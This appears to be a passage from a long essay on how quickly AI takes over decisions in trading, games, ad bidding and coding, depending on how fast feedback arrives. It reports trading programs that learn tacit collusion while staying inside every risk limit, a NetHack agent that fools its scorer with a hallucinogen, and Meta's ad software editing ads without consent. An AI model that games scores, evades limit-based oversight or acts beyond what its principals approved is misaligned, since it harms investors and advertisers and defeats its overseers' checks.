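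### What replaced approval of each trade

Nobody can approve four million trades one by one, so regulators and exchanges rely on automatic checks that don't require anyone to know whether a trade is a good idea.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes or duplicates. A broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule already applied to Knight in 2012. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the positions built up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace that morning, the account would have passed the limit in about a second.

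Exchanges enforce price bands that, for most large American companies, block trades more than 5% away from the average price of the past five minutes. Trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. The bands are well suited to stopping absurd prices like those of the flash crash, but they would probably have caught only some of Knight's errors, because the SEC links Knight's orders to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks.

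A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 normally triggers a market-wide halt, which stops all American share trading for 15 minutes, as happened on four days in March 2020. A kill switch cancels all of a single firm's open orders and blocks new ones. It does nothing until a person or program triggers it, and Knight's staff spent the morning looking for the cause while the orders kept going out.

Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many in exchange-traded funds, which made the funds hard to value. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) notes that algorithms have improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

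### Collusion that no limit would catch

These safeguards all screen for orders that are too large, too frequent or too far from recent prices. They would miss a group of programs that made trading slightly more expensive every day. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, show in simulations how programs could do this without an agreement between the firms.

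In the basic set-up, two traders know an asset's true value and other participants don't. If they trade heavily, the price moves towards that value and their profits shrink. Together they would earn the most by trading lightly, but each could gain by trading more while the other held back. The traders are programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of what each action earns in each situation. They can't communicate, and each is programmed to maximise only its own profit, yet they end up earning more than they would if they competed.

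They get there in two ways. When random trading by others is low and prices are informative, the programs learn something like a threat. If one trades heavily, the price moves, the other responds by trading heavily too, and both lose profit for a while. When there is a lot of randomness, they fail to learn what competition would reward. Suppose a cautious order always earns 2, while a bold one earns either 10 or −4 with equal chances, for an average of 3. A program that loses on its first bold order may never try another, so its low estimate stays wrong. A program that wins keeps placing bold orders, and later results correct any overestimate. At least half of such programs would settle for the cautious order, even though the bold one pays more on average. Fast, exact scores don't prevent this, because the program, like Hogarth's personnel manager, gets results only for the options it chose.

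The simulations, which Dou and colleagues call a proof of concept, are a long way from a real exchange. The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, or roughly three to 8,500 years if each round were one second of trading. The training took hours in a simulator, so firms could do it before trading real money, but their programs would then have to behave the same way against unfamiliar rivals.

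Other researchers disagree about how general the result is. HEC Paris' *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* reports that learning market makers also set prices well above competitive levels, even after long training. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning For Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025), subtitled "Competition Without Collusion", studies competing programs. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies an agreement and there was none. That is a fair point about language and perhaps about the law, but investors would still pay the higher costs.

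To detect this kind of harm, a regulator would need to know what prices would have been under real competition, which nobody observes. The harm is therefore hard to trace, even though feedback in this field is almost immediate. In the United States, the SEC's new leadership withdrew its proposed AI rules in 2025, according to Oninvest's *Collusion of robots*. RegAlert's *Human Involvement and Clear Responsibility Crucial for AI Deployment in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator, by contrast, wants firms to keep human oversight visible and is tightening its rules on algorithmic trading, partly because of the risk of collusion. But a person overseeing one of the programs in Dou and colleagues' simulations would see only steady profits and orders that stay within every limit.

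## Games, where a simulator supplies the feedback

The trading programs that learned to collude practised in a simulator, and they might behave differently in a real market. Chess doesn't have this problem because a simulated game that follows the rules is real chess, so what a program learns in practice also holds in a tournament.

A program can practise chess in a simulator without waiting the four hours that a professional may wait for a result. Without that speed, games would look like an awkward fit for the feedback view, because the score that counts comes only at the end, and four hours is far longer than a programmer waits for a test. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves. A game of Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, takes about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI's program made some 20,000 decisions.

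### Self-play, step by step

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned. It began with the rules and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each legal move and a forecast v of the final result. Training then repeats four steps:

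1. **Play.** AlphaZero plays both sides. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, favouring moves that look promising, and it tends to choose the move it explored most.
2. **Score the result.** The rules give the outcome z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. **Assign credit.** Each position gets the final result as its label, along with π, the share of the look-ahead that went to each move.
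4. **Update.** Training adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce the error below, and the next games use the improved network.

error = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises move preferences that differ from the look-ahead's, and the third keeps the settings small. Every position in a game is labelled with the game's result, so a winner's blunders get the same label as its good moves. Over millions of games, though, positions that follow blunders turn up more often in losses, and the forecast for them falls.

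The second term gives feedback on single moves. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a 60% probability, but the look-ahead finds that it usually loses and spends only 5% of its search on it. The update lowers the 60% even if AlphaZero wins the game. This kind of self-play therefore provides more than one bit of feedback per game, but only because the program can try a move, see what follows and take it back.

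| | Chess | Shogi (Japanese chess) | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Practice games** | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| **Training time** | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| **Thinking time per move** | 0.04 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| **Time to overtake a leading program** | 4 hours | Under 2 hours | 8 hours |

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. A professional who played five serious games every day would need about 24,000 years to play that many. At AlphaZero's pace of 0.04 seconds a move, an 80-move game takes about three seconds, while a four-hour tournament game takes about 4,500 times as long. To finish in nine hours, AlphaZero must also have played about 4,300 games at once, so shorter loops and parallel practice contributed about equally to its speed.

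AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It used the same method to learn each game but trained a separate network for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### A simulator slower than the real game

In Dota 2, the feedback was slow but plentiful. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, also by self-play. OpenAI ran practice games at about half normal speed, because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many. A practice game could take up to two hours, so the program's feedback loop was longer than a human player's. The program made up for this by learning from about 37 hours of play every second. Training took 180 days, spread over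 ten months.

Waiting until each game ended to send data for training worked badly, because by then the network had changed thousands of times and lessons from its old play were often useless or harmful. OpenAI switched to sending data after every 34 seconds of play. It also rewarded events during the game, such as collecting resources, using a scoring scheme that team members based on their knowledge of the game. These rewards were proxies for winning, and Berner and colleagues found them important to the program's success.

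OpenAI Five also gave less weight to rewards further in the future. If each step of T seconds multiplies a reward's weight by γ, the program effectively looks ahead

H = T / (1 − γ)

seconds. With T at 0.133 and γ at 0.9993, that is about three minutes, in a 45-minute game. Extending it to between six and twelve minutes made the program better, though with diminishing returns.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and OpenAI's staff wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. Even so, this is good evidence that a system can reach superhuman play despite a slow feedback loop if thousands of games can run at once. Games are much stronger evidence for the feedback view if it concerns how much scored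 practice a system gets in a day than if it concerns how long people wait for a result.

### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nobody has to keep a promise. Self-play works well in two-player contests because a strategy that no opponent can exploit also does well against people, but in Diplomacy a player needs other people's help.

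According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), programs that learned to communicate by talking only to each other would almost certainly not end up using English. Even in the version of Diplomacy without messages, programs trained purely by self-play do badly with people, who don't share their habits.

The remedy was to begin with records of human games. A model learns the probability τ(a) that a person would choose action a, and a planner then chooses actions in proportion to

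τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is how good the action looks and λ sets how closely the program sticks to human habits. Suppose people honour a border agreement 80% of the time, and breaking it is worth slightly more (0.6 against 0.5). With λ at 0.1, the program breaks it about 40% of the time. With λ at 0.02, it does so 97% of the time, and people will soon stop trusting it.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combined planning of this kind with a language model trained on human players' messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested it in two dozen games totaling over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently beat people through strategy, but it was weaker at deception and persuasion. A computer can simulate troop movements quickly, but at more than eight human hours a game, 44 million games with people would take some 370 million hours.

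Newer language models may be more persuasive than Cicero, and they could also stand in for human players during training. Practice games would then be easy to run, but someone would have to check that the models react to a broken promise as people do.

### Long and unfamiliar video games

Language models usually start a video game without having practised it millions of times. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reports that its model took 813 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*, while a developer kept improving the software that connected it to the game. A second run, with that software left unchanged, took 406.5 hours. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a small network trained by reinforcement learning had already beaten *Pokémon Red* that February, so a network that practised the game succeeded before a general model did. By 2026 general models had largely caught up, and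 Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots.

Pokémon walkthroughs are widely available online, so ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of learning. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, and players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% by September. In a similar run, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

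Part of this jump came from better memory. Astra scored only 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model. The results still challenge a strict version of the feedback view, because they required no AlphaZero-style practice on each game. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% with a freely available model that recorded each game's rules in files as it played, with no training on the test games. Skills from other work clearly carried over. But the games also respond immediately to every action, so a model can quickly correct a wrong guess about the rules.

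Some longer games are still hard for AI. NetHack, a dungeon game, can take over 10,000 actions, and death ends the game permanently. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a searchable log of everything that had happened. Each score estimates how often people who get that far go on to win. The best was 25.7% in a single run and 40.8% when an agent could play the same dungeon five times. With the same kind of log, an agent reached 97.4% on ARC-AGI-3, counting the better of two attempts at each game.

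Being able to reset the game and get an exact score doesn't guarantee success either. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) let agents edit and replay a recorded run 200 times to make it faster. On a short level of a simple game, the best runs took 18% longer than the human record. In Pokémon, the agents started from a run that took four times as long as the record and barely improved it. On one level, five of six models did 3.8 to 4.9 times better starting from nothing than from a slow route that already worked. Two hundred attempts is very little practice compared with AlphaZero's, so these results are stronger evidence that agents need many attempts than that they face a permanent limit.

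### Chess after the engines

IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterwards a person working with a chess engine could still play better than the engine alone. Eight large "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 let players use any software. In one, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, three grandmasters with computer help knocked out nearly all the entries that relied mainly on computers. The exception, ZackS, won the tournament and turned out to be two American amateurs working with several engines. *Modeling the Centaur* states that teams of people and engines outperformed both the best people and the best machines of the time.

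It is harder to say when this ended, because the tournaments stopped in 2008. The best evidence is *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which uses Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge thousands of performances. Among freestyle teams and engines of the same period, the teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. They fell just short of parity on the average size of mistakes, mainly because of one strong set of engine matches. When engines up to 2013 were included, the teams still led on agreement with Stockfish, and the two sides were close to parity on mistakes.

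The human contribution was therefore probably small by about 2013. *AI in Chess* (2026), a summary on a personal website, says it ended around 2014. Both dates are uncertain because judging moves with an engine is a poor substitute for matches between teams and engines. If they are roughly right, people could still contribute for about 16 years after a machine beat the world champion, in a field with almost ideal feedback.

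People still play chess and choose their own moves at the board, because competitions ban engines and audiences want to watch people. But when commentators disagree about whether a move was a mistake, the engine's evaluation settles it. Players also prepare with engines, and a ChessBase column describes the ideal as reaching a position that you have analysed with a computer and your opponent hasn't. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen now promotes a format with random starting positions, which TechSpot notes makes memorised engine lines largely useless. Engines have displaced human judgment about the best move, but they haven't displaced the players, more because of rules about who may compete than because of feedback.

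### When a simulator appears

Games have three features that are rare elsewhere. First, their exact rules can be given to the AI, as they were to AlphaZero, whereas nobody has the exact rules of an economy. Second, they can easily be reset, which is one of Karpathy's conditions for practice. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that every attempt in ARC-AGI-3 starts from the same state and that the same actions always give the same results. Third, the winner is not in dispute, as in chess.

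Even in games, the score can fail to measure what the designers wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a NetHack agent whose task was to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent took a hallucinogen that made another creature look like the Oracle, and the scoring program credited it with success.

Some AI agents can now build a simulator themselves when they lack one. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that predicts what each action in an unknown game will do. The agent checks the program against everything it has seen, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan one action at a time. If the game does something the program didn't predict, the agent stops and can revise the program. This method raised Claude Fable 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 58.7% to 99.2%, and the model needed 57% as many actions as people did.

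A good simulator can suddenly shorten a field's feedback loop. A decision that used to take a year to test may then take a second, and a forecast based on the old delay will place the field too late in the order in which AI displaces human judgment. Computer-checked proof has similarly sped up feedback in parts of mathematics.

How much a simulator helps depends on its accuracy. If it predicts each step correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets all n steps of a plan right is qⁿ. At 99.6% accuracy per step, that chance is 77% for a 65-step plan but 2% for a 1,000-step plan. Zeng and colleagues found that checking predictions against the real game mattered more than any other part of their system. Without this check, the score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9% to 52.4%.

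In a game, checking a simulator's prediction against the real result takes an instant. A simulator of a school system could run a thousand curricula overnight, but checking its prediction for even one of them would take as long as trying a curriculum in real schools does now.

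## Ad bidding, where the score stands in for the goal

Advertising software can learn from real people, so it doesn't need a simulator. A large platform shows billions of ads a day, so it can try a new rule on a small share of them and count the clicks within minutes. But a shop advertises to make profit that it wouldn't have made without the ad, and that profit is surprisingly hard to measure.

### One auction

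Suppose someone opens an article about hiking. While the page loads, the site requests an ad and shares some details about the page and the reader. Each interested advertiser's bidding program enters an auction for that single showing of an ad (an impression), as *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) describes. The highest bid usually wins, and the winner's ad appears, typically within a fraction of a second. Depending on the contract, the advertiser pays for the impression, for a click, or only for a conversion (a sale or some other action the advertiser wants).

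The program works out its bid roughly as

bid = m × v × p

where v is the advertiser's profit from a conversion before ad costs, p is the predicted probability that the impression leads to one, and m is a multiplier that depends on the type of auction and the budget.

Say a camping shop makes $40 on a tent. The program predicts a 1% chance that this reader clicks and a 3% chance that the reader buys after clicking, so p is 0.0003 and the impression is worth 1.2 cents. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the shop should bid the full 1.2 cents (m = 1). If the best rival bid is 0.9 cents, the shop pays 0.9 cents. Bidding more than 1.2 cents would only win extra impressions that cost more than they are worth.

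In a first-price auction, which Google's exchange for display ads adopted in 2019, the winner pays what it bid, so bidding the full 1.2 cents would leave the shop no profit. If the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.6 cents, the shop does best by bidding 0.6 cents. It wins only 37.5% of the time but gains 0.6 cents when it does.

The budget can lower the bid further. If the shop's money would run out by mid-afternoon, the program could cut every bid by 20% instead of stopping early. In a second-price auction, this drops exactly the impressions that cost more than 80% of what they are worth, which are the worst bargains. Deng and Mao (2021), in *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World*, cite earlier work showing that multiplying every bid by the same factor is the best strategy in such cases. In first-price auctions, a program may do much better by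 using different factors in different auctions, according to *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023).

### From keyword bids to a goal and a budget

In the early 2000s, an advertiser on Google entered the most it would pay for a click on each keyword, and someone updated those bids now and then. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal and Badanidiyuru, 2024) explains that with automated bidding, the advertiser submits a goal and some limits, and a program adjusts the bid in every auction. The goal might be to get as many sales as possible, and the limits might be a daily budget and an average cost per sale.

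Google offered a tool of this kind in 2007 and grouped later versions under the name Smart Bidding in 2016. Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, also decides where ads run across Google's search pages, YouTube, Gmail and other services. Meta introduced a similar product for online shops, called Advantage+, in 2022.

| Decision | Manual keyword campaign | Smart Bidding on search | Performance Max and Advantage+ |
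|---|---|---|---|
| **Bid in each auction** | Person, one bid per keyword or group | Software | Software |
| **Who sees the ad** | Person, through keywords | Mostly person, through keywords | Mostly software, within limits a person sets |
| **Text and images** | Person | Mostly person | Person supplies material, software combines or alters it |
| **Goal and budget** | Person | Person | Person |

The need for speed explains less of the shift to automated bidding than it does in millisecond trading. Even with manual bidding, nobody had to approve each bid, because Google's system automatically applied the amount the advertiser had set for a keyword. Manual bidding declined because a program with records of millions of past clicks can make a separate prediction for every reader, which a person can't do. A bid has to be quick only because it now depends on who has just opened the page.

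In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let companies create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026, supplying only a picture of the product and a budget. A year later Meta announced a platform that needs only context and guidance from the advertiser, according to Hale's *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (2026). Engage's *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager* (2026) reports that in October Meta added AI agents to the program advertisers use to manage their campaigns.

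By early December, Meta had most of the parts but had not clearly met the aim. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* that some of the October features were still in testing. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) notes that marketers could still edit the ads, for example by changing a video's length, captions or final scene. So an advertiser in 2026 can supply and edit the material, and choose the goal, budget, target cost, which actions count as conversions and what each is worth. It no longer decides what to bid for a particular person.

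Advertisers have less control than it seems even over the material in their ads. In *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, Rijo (2026) reports that agencies complained that Meta's Advantage+ had added links, translations and AI images to ads without their consent. One agency, Exverus, pulled ads that were already running. Meta's software therefore makes more of the decisions, but under terms that took effect on 30 October, the advertiser alone is responsible for such edits, which it may not have seen.

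### Purchases that arrive late

*Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) points out that the immediate reward is usually only a proxy, because sales lag behind clicks. The delay varies a lot between advertisers. In *MTL-MHOL* (2026), 34% of conversions at one company and 52% at the other came within five minutes of the first impression. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) found that 30% of conversions in data from the French ad company Criteo came within an hour of the click, half took more than a day, and 13% took more than two weeks.

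The delay between a click and a sale makes it hard for a program to learn from recent clicks. If it counts every click without a sale as a failure, it will underestimate p, because some of those people will buy later. If it waits two weeks before counting anything, it learns nothing from the newest campaigns, which made up 11.3% of the traffic in Criteo's data.

Olivier Chapelle, then at Criteo, proposed a way round this in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). He trained two models together, one for whether a click will ever lead to a conversion and another for how long the conversion will take. If the eventual probability is p and conversions arrive at rate λ, the chance of having seen one by time e after the click is

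p(1 − exp(−λe))

Suppose 2% of people who click on a tent ad buy, after an average of seven days, so λ is 1/7 per day. Out of 10,000 clicks, 200 will lead to a sale, but only about 27 will have done so after one day. A program that trains on the past 14 days of clicks, spread evenly, and treats every click without a sale so far as a failure would estimate the purchase rate at 1.14% and bid 43% too low.

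The bias also favours things people buy quickly. If the same program compares the tent with a water bottle that 1.5% of people who click will buy, nearly all within the hour, its estimate for the bottle will be close to the true rate. The program will therefore rank the bottle above the tent, even though more people will eventually buy the tent.

Chapelle's model corrects this by accounting for how long each click has gone without a sale. After one day without a sale, the chance that a click will still lead to a tent sale has fallen only from 2% to about 1.7%, so the delay is weak evidence that no sale will come. After 30 days the chance is about 0.03%, and the program can safely count the click as a failure.

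Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, argue that real delays often don't follow the formula's exponential curve, partly because people shop at certain times of day. They got better predictions by letting the data determine the curve's shape. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, studied delayed clicks on video ads at Twitter. They found that Chapelle's method did best with a simple model on public data but worse than the alternatives with a large neural network on Twitter's own data. In live tests, correcting for delay raised revenue per thousand ad requests by 55% over the naive approach.

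In *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*, Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) still call delayed feedback a major challenge. But it didn't stop the handover to automated bidding. As with lenders, a good archive made up for slow feedback, because late sales eventually arrive in large numbers and old ones show how late to expect the next.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

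The harder problem is knowing whether an ad caused a conversion. Advertisers have often credited a sale to the last ad the buyer clicked in the previous 30 days. That rule gives an exact score, but it credits ads with sales to people who had already decided to buy.

Suppose one person has a 10% chance of buying a tent without seeing the ad and 10.1% after seeing it, while for another the chance rises from 1% to 2%. The bid rule above uses the probability of a sale after the ad, so it offers about five times as much for the first person. But the ad adds ten times as much for the second. A profit-seeking bidder would use

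bid = m × v × (p₁ − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of a sale with and without the ad. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Better predictions of p₁ alone can even make things worse, by steering money towards loyal customers.

Something like this happened at eBay, where the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran large experiments on search ads. In 2012 eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and free links just below the ads picked up 99.5% of the lost clicks. The economists then switched off eBay's other search ads on Google in some American regions but not others. A conventional comparison of spending and sales had implied a return of over 1,000%, but the experiment put it at about −63%, meaning each dollar brought back about 37 cents of profit. The margin of error was wide and only just excluded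 breaking even. The ads did win over new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money on regular customers who would have come anyway. A less famous company might have got a better result, since fewer people would already have been looking for it.

Most advertisers couldn't learn even this much. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on ads. In a typical retail campaign, the ads cost 14 cents per person and the shop kept half of each sale as gross profit, so the ads had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. But sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, since most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot.

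By Lehr's rule, detecting a 35-cent effect takes 16 × 75² / 0.35², or about 735,000 people in each group. A sample that size is only enough to show that the ads had some effect. A campaign that breaks even raises sales by 28 cents, and distinguishing 28 cents from 35 takes about 18 million people per group.

Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from zero. The median retail experiment would have needed to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10% return from zero. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), gives a median confidence interval more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical firm couldn't rule out either a large profit or a large loss. Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may be different, because an ad's effect can be larger relative to the noise in their sales.

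Simply comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is a much worse way to measure its effect than a noisy experiment. When an ad costs half a cent to show and a sale brings in $30, the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If targeting picks out people who were already one percentage point more likely to buy, that gap is 60 times the effect the advertiser is looking for, and a bigger sample won't remove it.

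Lewis and Rao argue that such weak feedback puts little pressure on firms to spend the right amount. They found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry had vastly different advertising budgets. The budgets would probably be closer together if competition had been eliminating bad decisions.

### Ads that people learn to ignore

Platforms have a similar problem, since showing more ads usually raises revenue at once but can teach people to ignore them. Suppose an extra ad on each page raises revenue by 4% immediately, but people's willingness to click gradually falls by 6%, leaving the platform about 2% worse off. If most of the decline takes a few months, with a time constant of 60 days, revenue would still be up nearly 3% at the end of a two-week test, and the gain would disappear only after about two months.

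Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how they measured this effect on Google's search pages. For about three months, one group of users saw a changed version of the ads and another saw the usual version. Then both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

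This method produces no result until the three months are over. To track the change as it happened, Hohnhold and colleagues added a third group, which they chose anew each day from users who normally saw the unchanged ads. These users saw the changed ads for that day only, so they hadn't had time to learn from them. The gap between them and the long-term group showed how much the long-term group had learned so far.

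People became more willing to click after seeing relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after seeing poor ones. Google changed how it ranked ads in 2011 to account for this, and later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both the business and users, though short tests might have supported showing more ads.

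They also built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from short-term measures, so that routine decisions wouldn't have to wait three months. Google had more data about its users than almost any other company, but the model had very few cases to learn from, because each one was a whole study. The model also worked poorly for changes to the page's design.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond search. In a Facebook experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), hiding 82% of the ads raised the time people spent there by only 6%. That suggests ads don't drive many people away from Facebook, though it doesn't show whether people learn to ignore them.

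### The platforms' reply

Google and Meta can answer that they now offer lift tests, which use a random control group to estimate how many sales the ads added. In *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, Lewis, Rao and Reiley, then at Google and Microsoft, argue that such experimental platforms let firms measure effects they previously had to guess. In 2025 Meta also introduced a setting that makes its system aim for sales the ads are likely to have caused, instead of all sales that follow an ad. This brings the score closer to p₁ − p₀.

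An ad platform can average results across many advertisers' experiments, which no single advertiser can do. The median experiment in Lewis and Rao's study measured the return on advertising with a standard error of about 26 percentage points. Averaging 100 similar but independent experiments would cut that to about 2.6 points. A platform can therefore learn fairly precisely how well a kind of ad works on average, even if each advertiser's own result is mostly noise.

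But the average may not apply to a particular shop, so each shop still has to run its own test. Lewis and Rao expect experiments to favour very large firms for this reason. A test of a few weeks also misses slow effects, such as people learning to ignore the ads. The company that runs the test often also sells the ads and sets the bids, so it has an interest in the result.

### Handover without a measure of profit

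Advertisers handed bidding decisions to software when few of them could have known whether it raised their profits. They did have a track record to look at, as the feedback view predicts, but it recorded conversions and cost per conversion rather than profit. Catalini and colleagues expect firms in slow-feedback work to hand over decisions they can't properly check, and advertisers did the same even though they had plenty of fresh data.

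Software probably took over bidding more easily because advertisers had never known their returns very well, so hardly anyone had a proven record of profitable bids for it to beat. The low stakes also helped. A bad bid costs a cent or so, and the budget caps the total loss, whereas a clinic that tried out a sedation machine risked a death.

The feedback view therefore gets the order right here, but firms handed over bidding because a score was available, not because decisions improved. They did so whether or not the score tracked profit. To predict which work will be handed over next, a forecaster should perhaps look for numbers that arrive quickly and that managers already use to judge their staff, even where those numbers poorly measure what the firm is trying to achieve.

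## Code, and what its tests leave out

A programmer's tests are usually closer to the real goal than an advertiser's clicks, because whoever writes the tests can directly check the behaviour they want. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and software can pass all of them and still be insecure or hard to change.

### The loop a coding agent runs

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a customer who spends exactly £50 has to pay for it. An employee describes the problem to a coding agent, a language model that can open the shop's files and run commands. The agent then works roughly like this:

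1. It searches the files for the delivery rule.
2. It edits the rule from "more than 50" to "50 or more".
3. It runs the compiler, a program that translates the code into something the computer can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.
4. It runs the tests, which are small programs that each check one thing, such as whether a £60 order gets free delivery.
5. It reads the error message from a failed test and finds that the invoice page has its own copy of the old rule.
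6. It corrects that copy and runs the tests again.

Once everything passes, the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that people or programs can review before someone merges it into the shop's software. All this may take a few minutes, but other evidence about the change arrives later.

| Signal | Usual delay | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Seconds | Code that breaks the language's rules | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
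| Tests | Seconds to an hour | Wrong results in the cases somebody tested | Everything nobody tested |
| Human review | Hours to days | Misunderstood requests, clumsy design | Rare faults, unfamiliar attacks |
| Failures in use | Minutes to years | Faults that affect real users | Harm that nobody notices |
| Maintenance cost | Months to years | Code that is hard to change | Which decision made it hard |

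Feedback on code also becomes less exact the longer it takes to arrive. A test passes or fails, but two reviewers may disagree about the same change. If a project has slowed down after three years, the cause may be bad code, inexperienced staff or an overambitious plan.

### How far handover has gone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

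Counting this way gives more weight to work with many small steps. If a software job took ten times as many actions as other jobs, software could make up half of all actions but only 9% of jobs. The sample also covers only one company's models, and Claude itself sorted the actions into fields.

The same study covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. These users had moved from approving each action to supervising the agent, although some may have disliked the default setting from the start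 and only later changed it.

The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that users' trust was rising as well as the agent's ability.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows which decisions people left to the AI. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and listed the meaningful decisions in each. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

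This split fits the feedback view. The agent finds out within seconds whether a command worked, whereas the shop may need months of sales to learn whether free delivery was a good idea. But some of the split would remain even with a perfect agent, because users still have to say what they want. The study also excludes sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so people's overall share of the decisions is probably lower. It also has no data on whether anyone later used the code.

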